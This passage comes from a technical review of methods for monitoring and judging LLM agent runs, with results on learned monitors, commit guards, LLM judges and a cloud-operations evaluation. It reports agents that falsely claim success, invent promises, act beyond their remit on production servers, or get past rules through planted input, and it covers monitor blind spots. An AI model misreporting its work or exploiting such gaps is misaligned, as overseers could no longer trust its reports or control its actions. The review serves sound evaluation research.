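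The rule extraction seems fairly accurate, though the checks were small. Sharma and colleagues sampled ten extracted rules from the telecom tasks and found that the prompt fully supported nine, while the tenth was missing a condition. They also checked 13 reported violations of the reply rules by hand and found no false alarms. Evaluating a trace cost about two cents and took 139 seconds, which is affordable and fast enough for reviewing finished runs but much too slow for approving each tool call.

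### Monitors that learn normal behaviour

Some monitors learn from healthy runs, without needing rules, and raise an alarm when a new run looks different. The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) turns each step into a few dozen numbers that describe the agent's text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details such as the tool it called and the time taken. It learns to predict the next step's numbers, and a step counts as surprising when the prediction error is large.

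One odd step may be harmless, so the monitor adds up the surprise:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

S_t is the running total after step t, z_t is the surprise at that step relative to healthy runs, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the alarm goes off above 3.5. If every step has a surprise of 1.5, the total rises by 1 per step and the alarm goes off at the fourth step. A run that ends after three steps triggers no alarm.

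Dubey tested the monitor on AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs from another project that had 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs after filtering. The AUROC was 0.745. But when the threshold was set to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, the monitor detected only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random alarms on 5% of runs would catch.

Both figures can hold because AUROC compares runs across the whole range of scores, while detection at a 5% budget depends only on the highest ones. Take an invented set of 100 failed and 100 healthy runs:

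| Score | Failed runs | Healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 27 |
| 5 | 95 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 73 |

The monitor scores five failed runs higher than all 100 healthy ones, and each of the other 95 higher than 73 of the healthy ones. The AUROC is therefore (5 × 100 + 95 × 73) / 10,000, or about 0.74. The monitor raises an alarm only when a score is above the threshold. Keeping false alarms within 5% requires a threshold of at least 8, which catches only five failures. Catching the other 95 would mean false alarms on 27% of healthy runs.

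In AFTraj-2K, the monitor often had too little time to build up evidence. In 61% of the failures, the run ended within three steps of the first sign of trouble. Only 53 failures continued for at least nine steps after that sign. The monitor caught 27 of them, which made up most of its roughly 37 detections. On a second outside collection, ATBench, the AUROC was similar at 0.779, but the monitor detected 31.1% of unsafe runs. AUROC alone is therefore a poor guide to how a monitor will perform at a usable threshold.

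Another difficulty is that normal behaviour differs between agents. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on a Qwen2.5-7B agent and applied it to a Llama 3.1-8B agent doing the same tasks, the AUROC fell to 0.527 and 75% of healthy runs set off an alarm. Recalibrating it on the Llama agent raised the AUROC to 0.885.

An agent's normal behaviour may also be faulty. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, planted errors in documents for an early-stage auditing system and looked for unusual results across 220 runs. They couldn't tell the runs with planted errors from the clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together masked the effect of the errors.

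A fixed check may work better than a learned monitor when someone can state exactly what should hold. Dubey wrote one that uses the tool results an agent received to recalculate the total it reports. On one set of runs, the check caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the learned monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. Dubey had designed the check after looking at failures in those runs, so the more convincing result is from 120 later runs, where it caught 54% of failures, again with no false alarms.

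### The cost of false alarms

False alarms are the main drawback of run monitoring, and simple rules can produce many of them. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five generic rules that require approval before a risky action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending data out. They replayed a GPT-4o agent's runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. At least one rule fired in 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also in 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0 to 37.8%).

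If attacks are rare, most alarms at these rates would be false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain a successful attack and the other 980 are benign. The rules would flag 14 of the attacks and 287 of the benign runs, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real.

The rules performed poorly partly because an AgentDojo user sends one message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything, so every payment looks unapproved. In the banking tasks, where making payments is part of the job, the rules flagged 79.2% of benign runs. This needn't happen with every agent. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a data change in 52.5% of 1,980 τ-bench runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents. They couldn't measure attack detection there because τ-bench has no attacks.

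More specific rules also reduce false alarms. The payment rule on its own fired in 11 of 25 benign banking runs (44%). Kekatos and colleagues replaced it with a rule that fires only if the recipient hasn't appeared in the customer's earlier account data. False alarms fell to 6 of 25 (24%), but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the effect of specificity on commit guards, which check just before a write whether anything important has changed since the agent read the data. Suppose an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. Meanwhile, another process might add an audit note to the snapshot's record, which is harmless, or mark its validation as failed, which isn't. Zheng and colleagues ran scripted actions on a real database, with 1,600 harmless changes for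 each type of guard:

| Guard | When it blocks the write | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|---|
| Global epoch | Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| Version | The record has changed | 80% |
| Predicate | The conditions for the action no longer hold | 0% |

All three guards prevented every unsafe write that the written conditions covered. The predicate guard did so without blocking any harmless changes, but someone had to write the conditions for each action.

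Blocking can also make an agent less useful. *PolicyGuide* tests ToolGuard's guards by letting them block a GPT-5.4 agent's actions during the τ²-bench airline tasks. With the guards on, success rose from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks where the agent should refuse a change, but fell from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks where it should make a permitted change. Overall success fell from 64.0% to 57.5%. Some of this loss may come from the agent failing to recover after a justified block, so it isn't a direct measure of false alarms.

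The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the agent can do. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger monitoring when the stakes are high or the action is hard to undo, as with a money transfer. Extra alarms make more sense there than for an agent that schedules meetings. Sorting alarms by severity also reduces the work of reviewing them. Boston and colleagues sent 243 critical findings to people and left 10,210 less serious ones to automatic tracking. This is safe only if the severity labels are right.

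### What a monitor cannot see

A monitor can't enforce unwritten rules. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their written conditions didn't cover, such as another process starting to use a file the agent was about to delete. The predicate guard let the unsafe action through every time. The cruder epoch and version guards stopped three of the five, because those hazards happened to change the record. A guard that checks only calls that change data also misses mistakes in other steps, which matters for rules that cover a whole workflow, such as telecom troubleshooting.

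Monitoring can also miss violations because the trace lacks the events or details a rule needs. Kekatos and colleagues found no timestamps in AgentDojo or the two other safety collections they examined, so they had to invent logs to test the 24-hour consent rule. Information that is in the trace may not be trustworthy. One planted line naming an attacker's account as a known recipient defeated the improved payment rule in 94% of the banking runs the rule had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by accepting a recipient only if the name came from a look-up the agent had made. Zheng and colleagues found a similar problem when the version guard relied on the version number the agent supplied. Unsafe writes went through in 4.9% of decisions by three small models, compared with none when the software kept its own record of the number.

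Finally, rules about events can't assess what text means. Kekatos and colleagues applied their generic rules to R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records in which much of the harm lies in what the agent says, such as unsafe advice or leaked private information. The rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, and 16.3% of the safe ones. Even a rule about events may depend on text, for example when a customer replies "I suppose so" and the policy requires clear confirmation. *MENTOR* uses a second language model to turn such text into facts that its rules can test. The rules remain exact, but the verdict can still be wrong if that model misreads the text.

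## What does an LLM judge add, and when does its verdict mislead?

A coded rule can't determine whether "I suppose so" counts as clear confirmation. An LLM judge can read the whole exchange and give an answer, even for a request nobody planned for. But it explains wrong verdicts as fluently as right ones.

### How to build a judge

A judge's prompt contains some record of the run, a question and a format for the answer. Laksh Advani uses a basic version in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. The prompt contains the conversation, with the tool calls and their results, and the question of whether the agent successfully completed the user's task. The judge returns true or false, plus a confidence from 0 to 1.

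*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a longer prompt to check a refund agent. (Hadi Mohammadi did not work on the survey by Mohammadi, Li and colleagues.) The prompt contains an eight-rule procedure, a list of six possible faults and every step of the run. The judge first writes out its reasoning, then states whether the run is faulty, which step went wrong first, what type of fault it was, and how confident it is. The reasoning can affect the verdict only if it comes first, because a language model writes from left to right.

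*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has the judge evaluate computer-use agents in still more detail. For every step, the judge identifies the subgoal the agent was working on and assesses whether that subgoal was feasible at that point and whether the agent made progress.

| Design | What the judge receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Reply-only | The request and the final reply | Pass or fail |
| Transcript | The conversation, usually with tool calls and results | Pass or fail, often with a confidence |
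| Step-by-step | Every step, often with the required procedure | The first wrong step, or a verdict on each step |
| Rubric-guided | The run and a list of criteria | A verdict or score for each criterion |
| Agent-as-judge | The run and tools for gathering evidence | A verdict that draws on its own checks |

In all but the last design, the evaluator decides in advance what the judge will see. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this as:

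ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the run, C is any supporting material, such as a rubric, and ŷ is the verdict. If x and C don't show whether a refund reached the customer's account, the judge's verdict on that point is a guess. An agent-as-judge can check the account. It chooses each check based on the results of earlier ones, until it has enough information for a verdict. You et al. also include judges that follow a fixed sequence of checks, as long as the verdict uses the results, but exclude voting among several copies of the same judge.

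Agentic judges don't always outperform non-agentic ones. On RM-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, You and colleagues report a score of 83.7% for TIR-Judge-8B, which uses tools while it reasons. The other four agentic judges, most of them built on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, scored between 50.2% and 66.9%, while three non-agentic judges scored between 70.4% and 73.9%. However, RM-Bench is a poor test of gathering evidence because it supplies two finished answers and has no database or files to inspect. Tools also bring new risks. A judge that opens web pages or files may encounter hidden instructions in them, and one with write access could change the data it is supposed to inspect.

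### What a judge can assess without a written answer

A retail customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. The agent said this was possible and asked for confirmation. But the cancellation tool works only on whole orders, so the agent cancelled the whole order, and no step returned an error. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, ran this case through LiteTrajEval, their judging system at Huawei. The judge flagged the cancellation and traced it to the agent's earlier claim that it could cancel only the hose. A check against a gold database would also have failed the run, but only if someone had written that database for this conversation, and the check wouldn't have shown where the misunderstanding began.

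Judges can also assess qualities that nobody can fully specify in advance, such as whether a reply is polite or useful. *ParaAgent* (2026) uses a Qwen3-235B judge to rate answers, and compares its verdicts with human labels on 100 runs. The judge and the human labels agreed on answer quality in 89% of runs, faithfulness in 83% and usefulness in 81%. These are raw agreement rates, so they may overstate the judge's reliability if most of the answers were good.

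Solutions that a test's designers didn't foresee are harder to judge. Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench test after finding a better solution to a booking problem by using a loophole in the airline's policy. A judge could recognise that the customer was better off, but it would still have to decide whether the airline would accept the loophole, and judges with different instructions could reasonably disagree about that.

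### False success

An agent may tell a customer that a $686 refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. To see how common such false successes are, Advani collected 9,876 runs from τ²-bench's public leaderboard, of which 1,730 had failed. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

A program sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as a claim of success. "I'm unable to" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of wording, or neither, counted as unclear.

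| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The rate also varied widely by agent, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The rate may be low in telecom because the simulated customer can check the state of their own phone, which makes a false claim easier to expose. But telecom is the only such domain and has only 15 cases, so this effect can't be separated from other differences.

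A person labelled 200 of the failures and agreed with the program on 91.5% of them. But the program doesn't check whether the agent's claim is true. If an agent makes a forbidden cancellation and then correctly reports that the flight "has been cancelled", the run counts as a false success because its score is 0. Some of the airline and retail cases may therefore be truthful reports of actions the agent shouldn't have taken.

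Advani found a similar pattern in AppWorld, where agents use code to manage personal apps such as email and payments. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Agents built on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. That figure excludes runs that ended without a record and agent designs that never record a failure.

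### Why the judges missed it

Advani tested five judges on 295 τ²-bench runs, split roughly equally among false successes, honest failures and real successes. The table gives the AUROC for telling false successes from real ones.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
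| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| No agent messages | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Full run and task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | not tested | not tested |

No combination exceeded 0.65. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, so this result doesn't set a limit for newer models.

The prompts may be part of the problem. They ask whether the agent completed the user's task and, as printed, don't include the airline's policy, so a judge could fairly answer yes when an agent makes a forbidden cancellation at the customer's request.

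Adding the task specification, which lists the expected actions, to the full run raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529. It helped two of the three judges, though by surprisingly little for a prompt that contains the answer. Advani argues that the judges don't lack information, because the specification moved Sonnet from 0.640 to 0.632. But the 0.640 comes from the prompt without the closing message, so that comparison changes two things at once.

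Advani proposes that confident closing messages mislead the judges, and two results support this. GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 all rated failed runs with confident endings as more complete than those with honest endings, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a 0-to-1 scale. In a small follow-up, GPT-4o rewrote the honest endings of failed runs to claim success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs.

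Confident language can explain at most part of the judges' errors, however, because they still did poorly without it. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score by only 0.064 and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. With all of the agent's messages removed, the best score was 0.605. The judges also had trouble telling from the tool calls alone whether the agent had acted correctly.

### Can word counts do better?

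Advani also trained simple classifiers on labelled runs to detect false success from counts of words and word pairs. The classifiers give less weight to words and pairs that appear in most runs. One classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks absent from the training data. On AppWorld, where the "words" are the names of the agent's app calls, it reached 0.95.

There is an obvious objection to the τ²-bench result. Every false success contains a phrase such as "has been processed", because that is how it got its label. The successful runs in the comparison didn't have to contain one. A classifier could therefore score well by spotting the labelling phrases, and its most useful features do include "has been" and "successfully". Advani answers with three controls:

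- **Removing the 30 most useful features** lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939. But the classifier used 1,859 features, and those 30 carried just 22% of the total importance, so related words could have taken their place.
- **Training without the closing message** gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone. This is stronger evidence, since the labels depend only on that message. But both figures are close to the results from an easier test in which the same tasks appear in the training and test data. The classifier may have partly learned which tasks agents usually fail.
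- **Repeating the study on AppWorld** avoids the overlap, because the labels come from the recorded status and the features from the app calls. But all of these runs had failed. The classifier separated failures that the agent recorded as successes from failures it recorded as failures, which doesn't show that it can tell a failed run from a successful one.

The controls make it unlikely that the classifier merely repeats the labelling rule, but they don't show how much the overlap inflates its score. A cleaner test would compare false successes only with real successes whose closing messages contain the same phrases.

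The AppWorld test of the judges has a related flaw: the agent had failed in all 200 runs. Advani asked three judges whether the agent had completed its task in each run. A perfect judge would answer no every time, and if it was equally confident each time, its AUROC would be 0.5. The best score, 0.54 from GPT-4o, is therefore weak evidence of whether judges can detect failure.

Advani also reports that if people review the 10% of runs that look most suspicious, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and Sonnet 4.5 finds 13%. This comparison isn't fair, because the published precision figures imply that Sonnet had far more false successes to find. Out of 1,000 runs, each method flags 100. Half of the classifier's flags are correct, and those 50 runs are 72% of the false successes, so there were about 69 in total. Sonnet's 58 correct flags are 13% of the false successes, so there were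 about 446. Even a perfect judge could catch only 22% of those by flagging 100 runs.

The classifier still does better on AUROC, which doesn't depend on this mix. On the runs used to test the judges, it scored 0.834, against 0.640 for the best judge. A weighted average of the two scored 0.855. But the classifier needs training runs with known outcomes, which a live service lacks, and it transfers poorly. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, averaged only 0.67 to 0.70.

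### High recall without detection

Mohammadi tests LLM judges by planting faults in correct runs. A script handles refund requests without errors, then a program changes one step and replays the run, so the faulty runs and the location of each fault are known. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

Four of the faults leave the final reply unchanged. In one, the agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. A judge that sees only the request and the reply can't detect this. Yet a Qwen2.5 14B judge with only that information flagged 17 of the 50 faulty runs, an apparent recall of 34%.

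The explanation is that it also flagged 17 of the 50 clean runs from which the faulty ones came. Mohammadi calls the difference between the two rates paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

Here Δ is 0.34 − 0.34 = 0. The judge flagged replies for something unrelated to the fault. Stopping too early does change the reply, and for that fault the judge flagged all 50 faulty runs and 17 of the originals, so Δ is 1.00 − 0.34 = 0.66.

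The table compares this judge with the same model when it sees every step and the prompt tells it to check each one.

| Planted fault | Reply-only: recall | Reply-only: Δ | Step-by-step: recall | Step-by-step: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Invented product code | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Skipped eligibility check | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Wrong refund amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
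| Stopped too early | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Invented promise in the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The reply-only judge tended to flag runs that ended in a refund, including 23 of 34 clean ones. It flagged none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent passed an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request to a human. This tendency makes the judge appear twice as good at catching wrong refund amounts as wrong tools, because wrong amounts occur only in runs that end in a refund.

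Even the apparent recall changed when Mohammadi reran the same model and prompt in October on a newer version of the serving software. Recall on the four undetectable faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while Δ stayed at zero.

The October runs also measured separately the effects of showing the judge the steps and telling it to check them. When the judge saw every step but was asked only about the reply, it reached a Δ of 0.69 on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged. Telling it to check each step raised this to 1.00, but the same instruction did not help when the judge couldn't see the steps.

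Even when the judge checked every step, it often missed invented promises in the agent's reply. In one run the agent told the customer that it had "also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared in the run. The judge approved all six steps and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. Of the four invented promises in the test, it caught a voucher offered as an apology 8 times out of 8, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A majority vote of three verdicts didn't help, because all three were wrong on most of the missed promises.

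The perfect scores on planted faults also don't carry over to an agent's own mistakes. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 requests. A rule checker flagged 13 of those runs, all for stopping too early. The step-by-step judge caught 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same October tests. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the request. The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, while the step-by-step judge flagged 4 of those 47.

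### Judges that fail good runs

A judge can also be far too strict. Mohammadi gave the step-by-step prompt to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99% and its false-alarm rate was 100%.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found much the same with a larger judge. They showed Mistral-Small-24B the transcripts of 660 τ-bench runs by a Llama 3.1 8B agent and asked for a failure score from 0 to 100. The judge scored 640 runs at 100 and the other 20 at 0. All 64 successful runs were among the 640 it failed, so the 20 it passed were all failures. Its verdict was still right 87% of the time because about 90% of the runs were failures, so overall accuracy would hide the problem.

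The two extreme scores might have hidden finer judgments, so Naagarajan and Streif also asked a yes-or-no question and measured the probability the model assigned to "failed". The AUROC was 0.433, no better than guessing. They point out that some τ-bench tasks require no change to the database, so a correct run can end in the same polite transfer to a human as a failed one. Without the task's requirements, a judge can't distinguish the two. The experiment used one judge and one basic prompt, and they don't treat the result as a limit on what judges can do.

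Whether a judge errs towards passing or failing runs depends partly on the model. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on runs by phone-operating agents and examined the cases that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of 48 such cases were false fails, while with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were false passes.

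Both models relied too much on surface signs, and sometimes passed a run because the screen looked right, without checking what was on it. GPT-5-mini often looked mainly at the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. Qwen2.5-VL-72B accepted partly finished tasks and overlooked conditions, such as a request for the nearest car park.

### What better inputs gain

The phone study has 931 runs with human labels, of which 53% are successes. Four agents produced them, based on GPT-5-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, UI-TARS-72B and Llama 3.3 70B. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that a simple judge became more accurate when it could see how the run unfolded:

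| Judge | Last screenshot only | Up to 48 screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 83.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.7% | 84.9% |

More screenshots helped only while they stayed legible. With the same total number of pixels, GPT-5-mini scored 90.3% on 12 sharper screenshots but 86.7% on 192 tiny ones. More elaborate judging methods gained little. With GPT-5-mini, the best of them scored 90.6% but used about six times as many tokens as the simple judge.

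These judges did much better than the ones in Advani's study, probably because a screenshot often shows the result directly. When a phone agent sets an alarm, the alarm appears in the screenshot. A customer-service transcript may show that a refund went through, but whether the agent should have issued it depends on the policy.

LiteTrajEval, the system that caught the garden-hose error, is designed to give the judge a shorter and clearer record. An LLM writes pattern-matching rules in advance to mark tool results that look like errors or warnings. The software then removes repetition and shortens the record to 50,000 characters, keeping more text from the marked steps. A single call to the judge returns scores against a rubric, the steps that probably went wrong, and an explanation.

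Phan and colleagues tested LiteTrajEval on 73 failed runs, 29 of them from τ-bench's retail tasks. On the retail runs, the pattern rules alone flagged 31.0%, and adding a GPT-5-mini judge raised this to 89.6%. Because every run had failed, a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the test doesn't measure how often LiteTrajEval would fail a good run.

The test is more informative about locating failures. LiteTrajEval named a step within three steps of the human annotation for 82.1% of the retail failures it detected. AgentRx, an existing system that calls the judge several times, reached 59.2% with the same model, GPT-5-mini. LiteTrajEval cost $0.42 for all 73 runs, compared with $2.46 for AgentRx. However, the measure doesn't penalise extra guesses. In the garden-hose case, LiteTrajEval named three steps and AgentRx one, so part of LiteTrajEval's higher score may come from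 naming more steps.

Rubrics can make judges very accurate when each criterion is narrow. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5, working inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, judged runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 tasks. It agreed with human judgments on about 96% of 941 separate decisions, with a kappa of 0.90. GPT-5.5 is the newest judge among these studies, so the high agreement may be due as much to the model as to the rubric.

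Some criteria remain difficult for LLM judges because they concern the whole run. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges based on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed well with people on specific questions about coding agents, such as whether the agent had left its environment intact. The judges struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log and working out the combined effect.

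Writing a rubric also requires some of the work that a judge was supposed to save, because someone has to decide which criteria matter for each kind of task, much as they would for a ground-truth specification. If they leave out a criterion, the judge won't assess it, and high agreement with people who used the same rubric won't reveal the omission.

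## What did one framework with all three layers find?

Akshathala and colleagues tried all three layers on the same cloud-operations tasks and presented the results at a software engineering workshop in April 2026. The checks on the logs found faults that the completion rate did not reflect. The results of these checks also conflicted with the scores from two kinds of LLM judge, and most of those conflicts remain unexplained.

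### Three tasks, nine runs

The agents ran on MOYA, a framework that Parthasarathy, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering LLM Powered Multi-agent Framework for Autonomous CloudOps*, built with MontyCloud. It passes each request to agents that specialise in one kind of work. For the experiment, the agents used GPT-4o and a memory store called Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the servers, logs and policies, which the agents reached through tools, so no real cloud system was at risk. There were three scenarios:

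- In the cost scenario, one agent has to cut a cloud bill by 30% by shutting down underused servers. The policy covers putting non-production servers first, verifying which environment a server belongs to, and getting approval from the CAB (normally a change advisory board, which signs off on changes to live systems).
- In the storage scenario, one agent has to secure sensitive data that has been publicly accessible for five days. It must turn on logging before changing the access policy, and must not lock out authorised services.
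- In the slowdown scenario, several agents have to find out why a payment service's response time has worsened by 60%. The cause is a network misconfiguration from five minutes earlier.

Each scenario ran three times. The baseline evaluation measured whether the agents met the objective and what share of the required tools they used. The framework added checks that a program ran on the logs afterwards, so the experiment doesn't separate what the static layer found from what the dynamic layer did.

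| Measure | Cost | Storage | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion (baseline) | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Required tools used (baseline) | 80% | 97% | 62% |
| Diagnosis before action (tool sequence) | 100% | 33% | 53% |
| Mandatory calls with required parameters | 100% | 67% | 62% |
| Policy looked up before acting (policy adherence) | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Dependencies looked up before acting | 100% | 0% | 67% |
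| Memory recall | 37.9% | 13.1% | 50.7% |
| Memory F1 | 31.1% | 18.1% | 51.3% |
| LLM judge, overall score | 72% | 85% | 100% |
| Agent-as-judge, tests passed | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 19 of 21 |
| LLM failures per run | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Tool failures per run | 1.00 | 2.33 | 7.67 |
| Memory failures per run | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3.67 |
| Environment failures per run | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Cost per run | $0.041 | $0.064 | $0.082 |
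| Time per run | 160 s | 187 s | 204 s |

The cost and time for the storage scenario follow from the published averages. "Policy adherence" here measures only whether the agent looked up the policy before acting, not whether the policy allowed the action.

### What the log checks added

In the storage runs, the agent scored almost perfectly on the baseline measures, securing the data every time and using 97% of the required tools. However, it diagnosed the problem before acting in only one run out of three, and it never looked up dependencies before making changes. Part of the task was to keep authorised services connected, so if those services did stay connected, it was by luck, and the runs were near misses.

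The agent also retrieved only 13.1% of the facts on the gold list. It may have acted on too little information without this causing a problem, or the list may include facts that the task didn't need. Akshathala and colleagues wrote the gold standard themselves and acknowledge that it may not reflect every valid solution. They report no independent review of the runs that could settle the question.

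In the slowdown scenario, memory recall varied by the type of retrieval. It was 61.1% when the agents needed a single fact, such as the normal response time, but only 26.5% when they had to link several facts and 29.8% when they had to work out the timing of events. Everything they retrieved for those two harder types was relevant, but they missed most of what they needed. Timing was central to this scenario because the main clue was a configuration change shortly before the service slowed down.

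These results are good evidence that a completion rate leaves out a lot, but weaker evidence that the framework detects faults accurately. The two baseline measures have the same values in both evaluations, so the framework's extra findings come from measuring more things. To test its accuracy, people would have to check the faults it reported and count how often it flagged sound runs.

### A perfect score for the runs with the most failures

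The LLM judge read the execution logs and gave scores for completion, safety, memory and reasoning, plus an overall score. It gave the slowdown scenario 100% on every item. But according to the log checks, the agents had completed that task in one run out of three and had never looked up the policy before acting. They had also changed production servers that they were supposed to leave alone.

The failures in the table add up to about 3.3 per run for the cost scenario, 6.0 for storage and 14.3 for the slowdown. The judge's overall scores were 72%, 85% and 100%, so they rose with the number of failures, when one would hope to see them fall. Three scenarios are too few to establish a pattern, and a longer task leaves more room for failures.

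One possible explanation is that the judge didn't read all the runs. It produced only 1,277 tokens of output in the whole experiment. If it scored all nine runs, it used about 140 tokens for each set of five scores and the reasons for them. If it scored one run per scenario, it used about 425 tokens per set, which seems more plausible. If the judge read only one slowdown run, and that run was the successful one, the 100% for completion was correct.

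The 100% for memory would still be wrong. If the published figures are simple averages over three runs, one run with perfect recall would have raised the average to at least 33.3%, but recall on linked facts was 26.5%. The safety score is harder to rule out, since an agent can act safely without opening the policy, and the changes to production servers may have happened in the other two runs.

Akshathala and colleagues don't name the judge model. But the token counts and costs for the agents and both judges fit the same prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. This suggests that GPT-4o, which produced the runs, also judged them.

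### The agent that stopped to ask

The cost scenario has a completion rate of 0% because the agent stopped to ask for permission before shutting down any servers. The LLM judge gave it 60% for completion. Stopping may have been right, since the policy called for CAB approval and Parthasarathy and colleagues designed MOYA to balance autonomy with human control. Readers can't tell from either score whether an agent was right to wait or failed to find the servers.

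*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) avoids this problem by treating a request for permission as a separate response from acting, asking for a missing fact or refusing. When an agent ended a test by asking a question, Pochampally replied with a standard approval and let the test continue. A plain "yes" resolved 97.5% of simple permission questions. The same approach in the cost scenario would have shown whether the agent went on to shut down the right servers.

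The 33% policy adherence logged for this scenario is also puzzling. Akshathala and colleagues interpret it as the agent acting without consulting safety guidelines, but if the agent stopped before shutting anything down, it isn't clear what those actions were.

The agent-as-judge, by contrast, passed the same agent on all six tests and reported that it had adhered to policies. The agent-as-judge set new tests of each capability instead of grading the original runs, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The agent could evidently follow the policy when asked to, but it didn't look the policy up in two of the three original runs.

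Pochampally found a similar gap between what models endorse and what they do. All ten models stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate was 47.5% when judging and 4.2% when acting. An audit that tests each capability separately by asking for it can therefore overestimate how careful an agent will be on its own.

In the slowdown scenario, the agent-as-judge found that one agent missed a configuration look-up and another skipped a policy check before making a change. The second finding fits the 0% policy adherence in the logs, and both conflict with the LLM judge's perfect scores.

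### No rule for an overall result

Akshathala and colleagues write that the framework combines the static and dynamic results to measure correctness and reliability, but they give no formula, weights or pass mark. The storage agent completed every run and got 85% from the LLM judge but never looked up dependencies, and the framework has no rule for deciding whether it passes.

The LLM judge's overall score has a similar problem. For the storage scenario, the judge gave 90% for completion, 85% for safety, 70% for memory and 80% for reasoning. The mean of these is 81.25%, but the overall score is 85%. The judge may have generated the overall score separately instead of calculating it from the other four.

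The failure counts are also hard to reconcile with the other figures. The slowdown scenario had the best memory F1 but the most memory failures, probably because it required more look-ups. It also had the fewest LLM failures, even though skipped policy checks were the main type of LLM failure and policy adherence was 0%. The published definitions don't explain this.

### How much can nine runs show?

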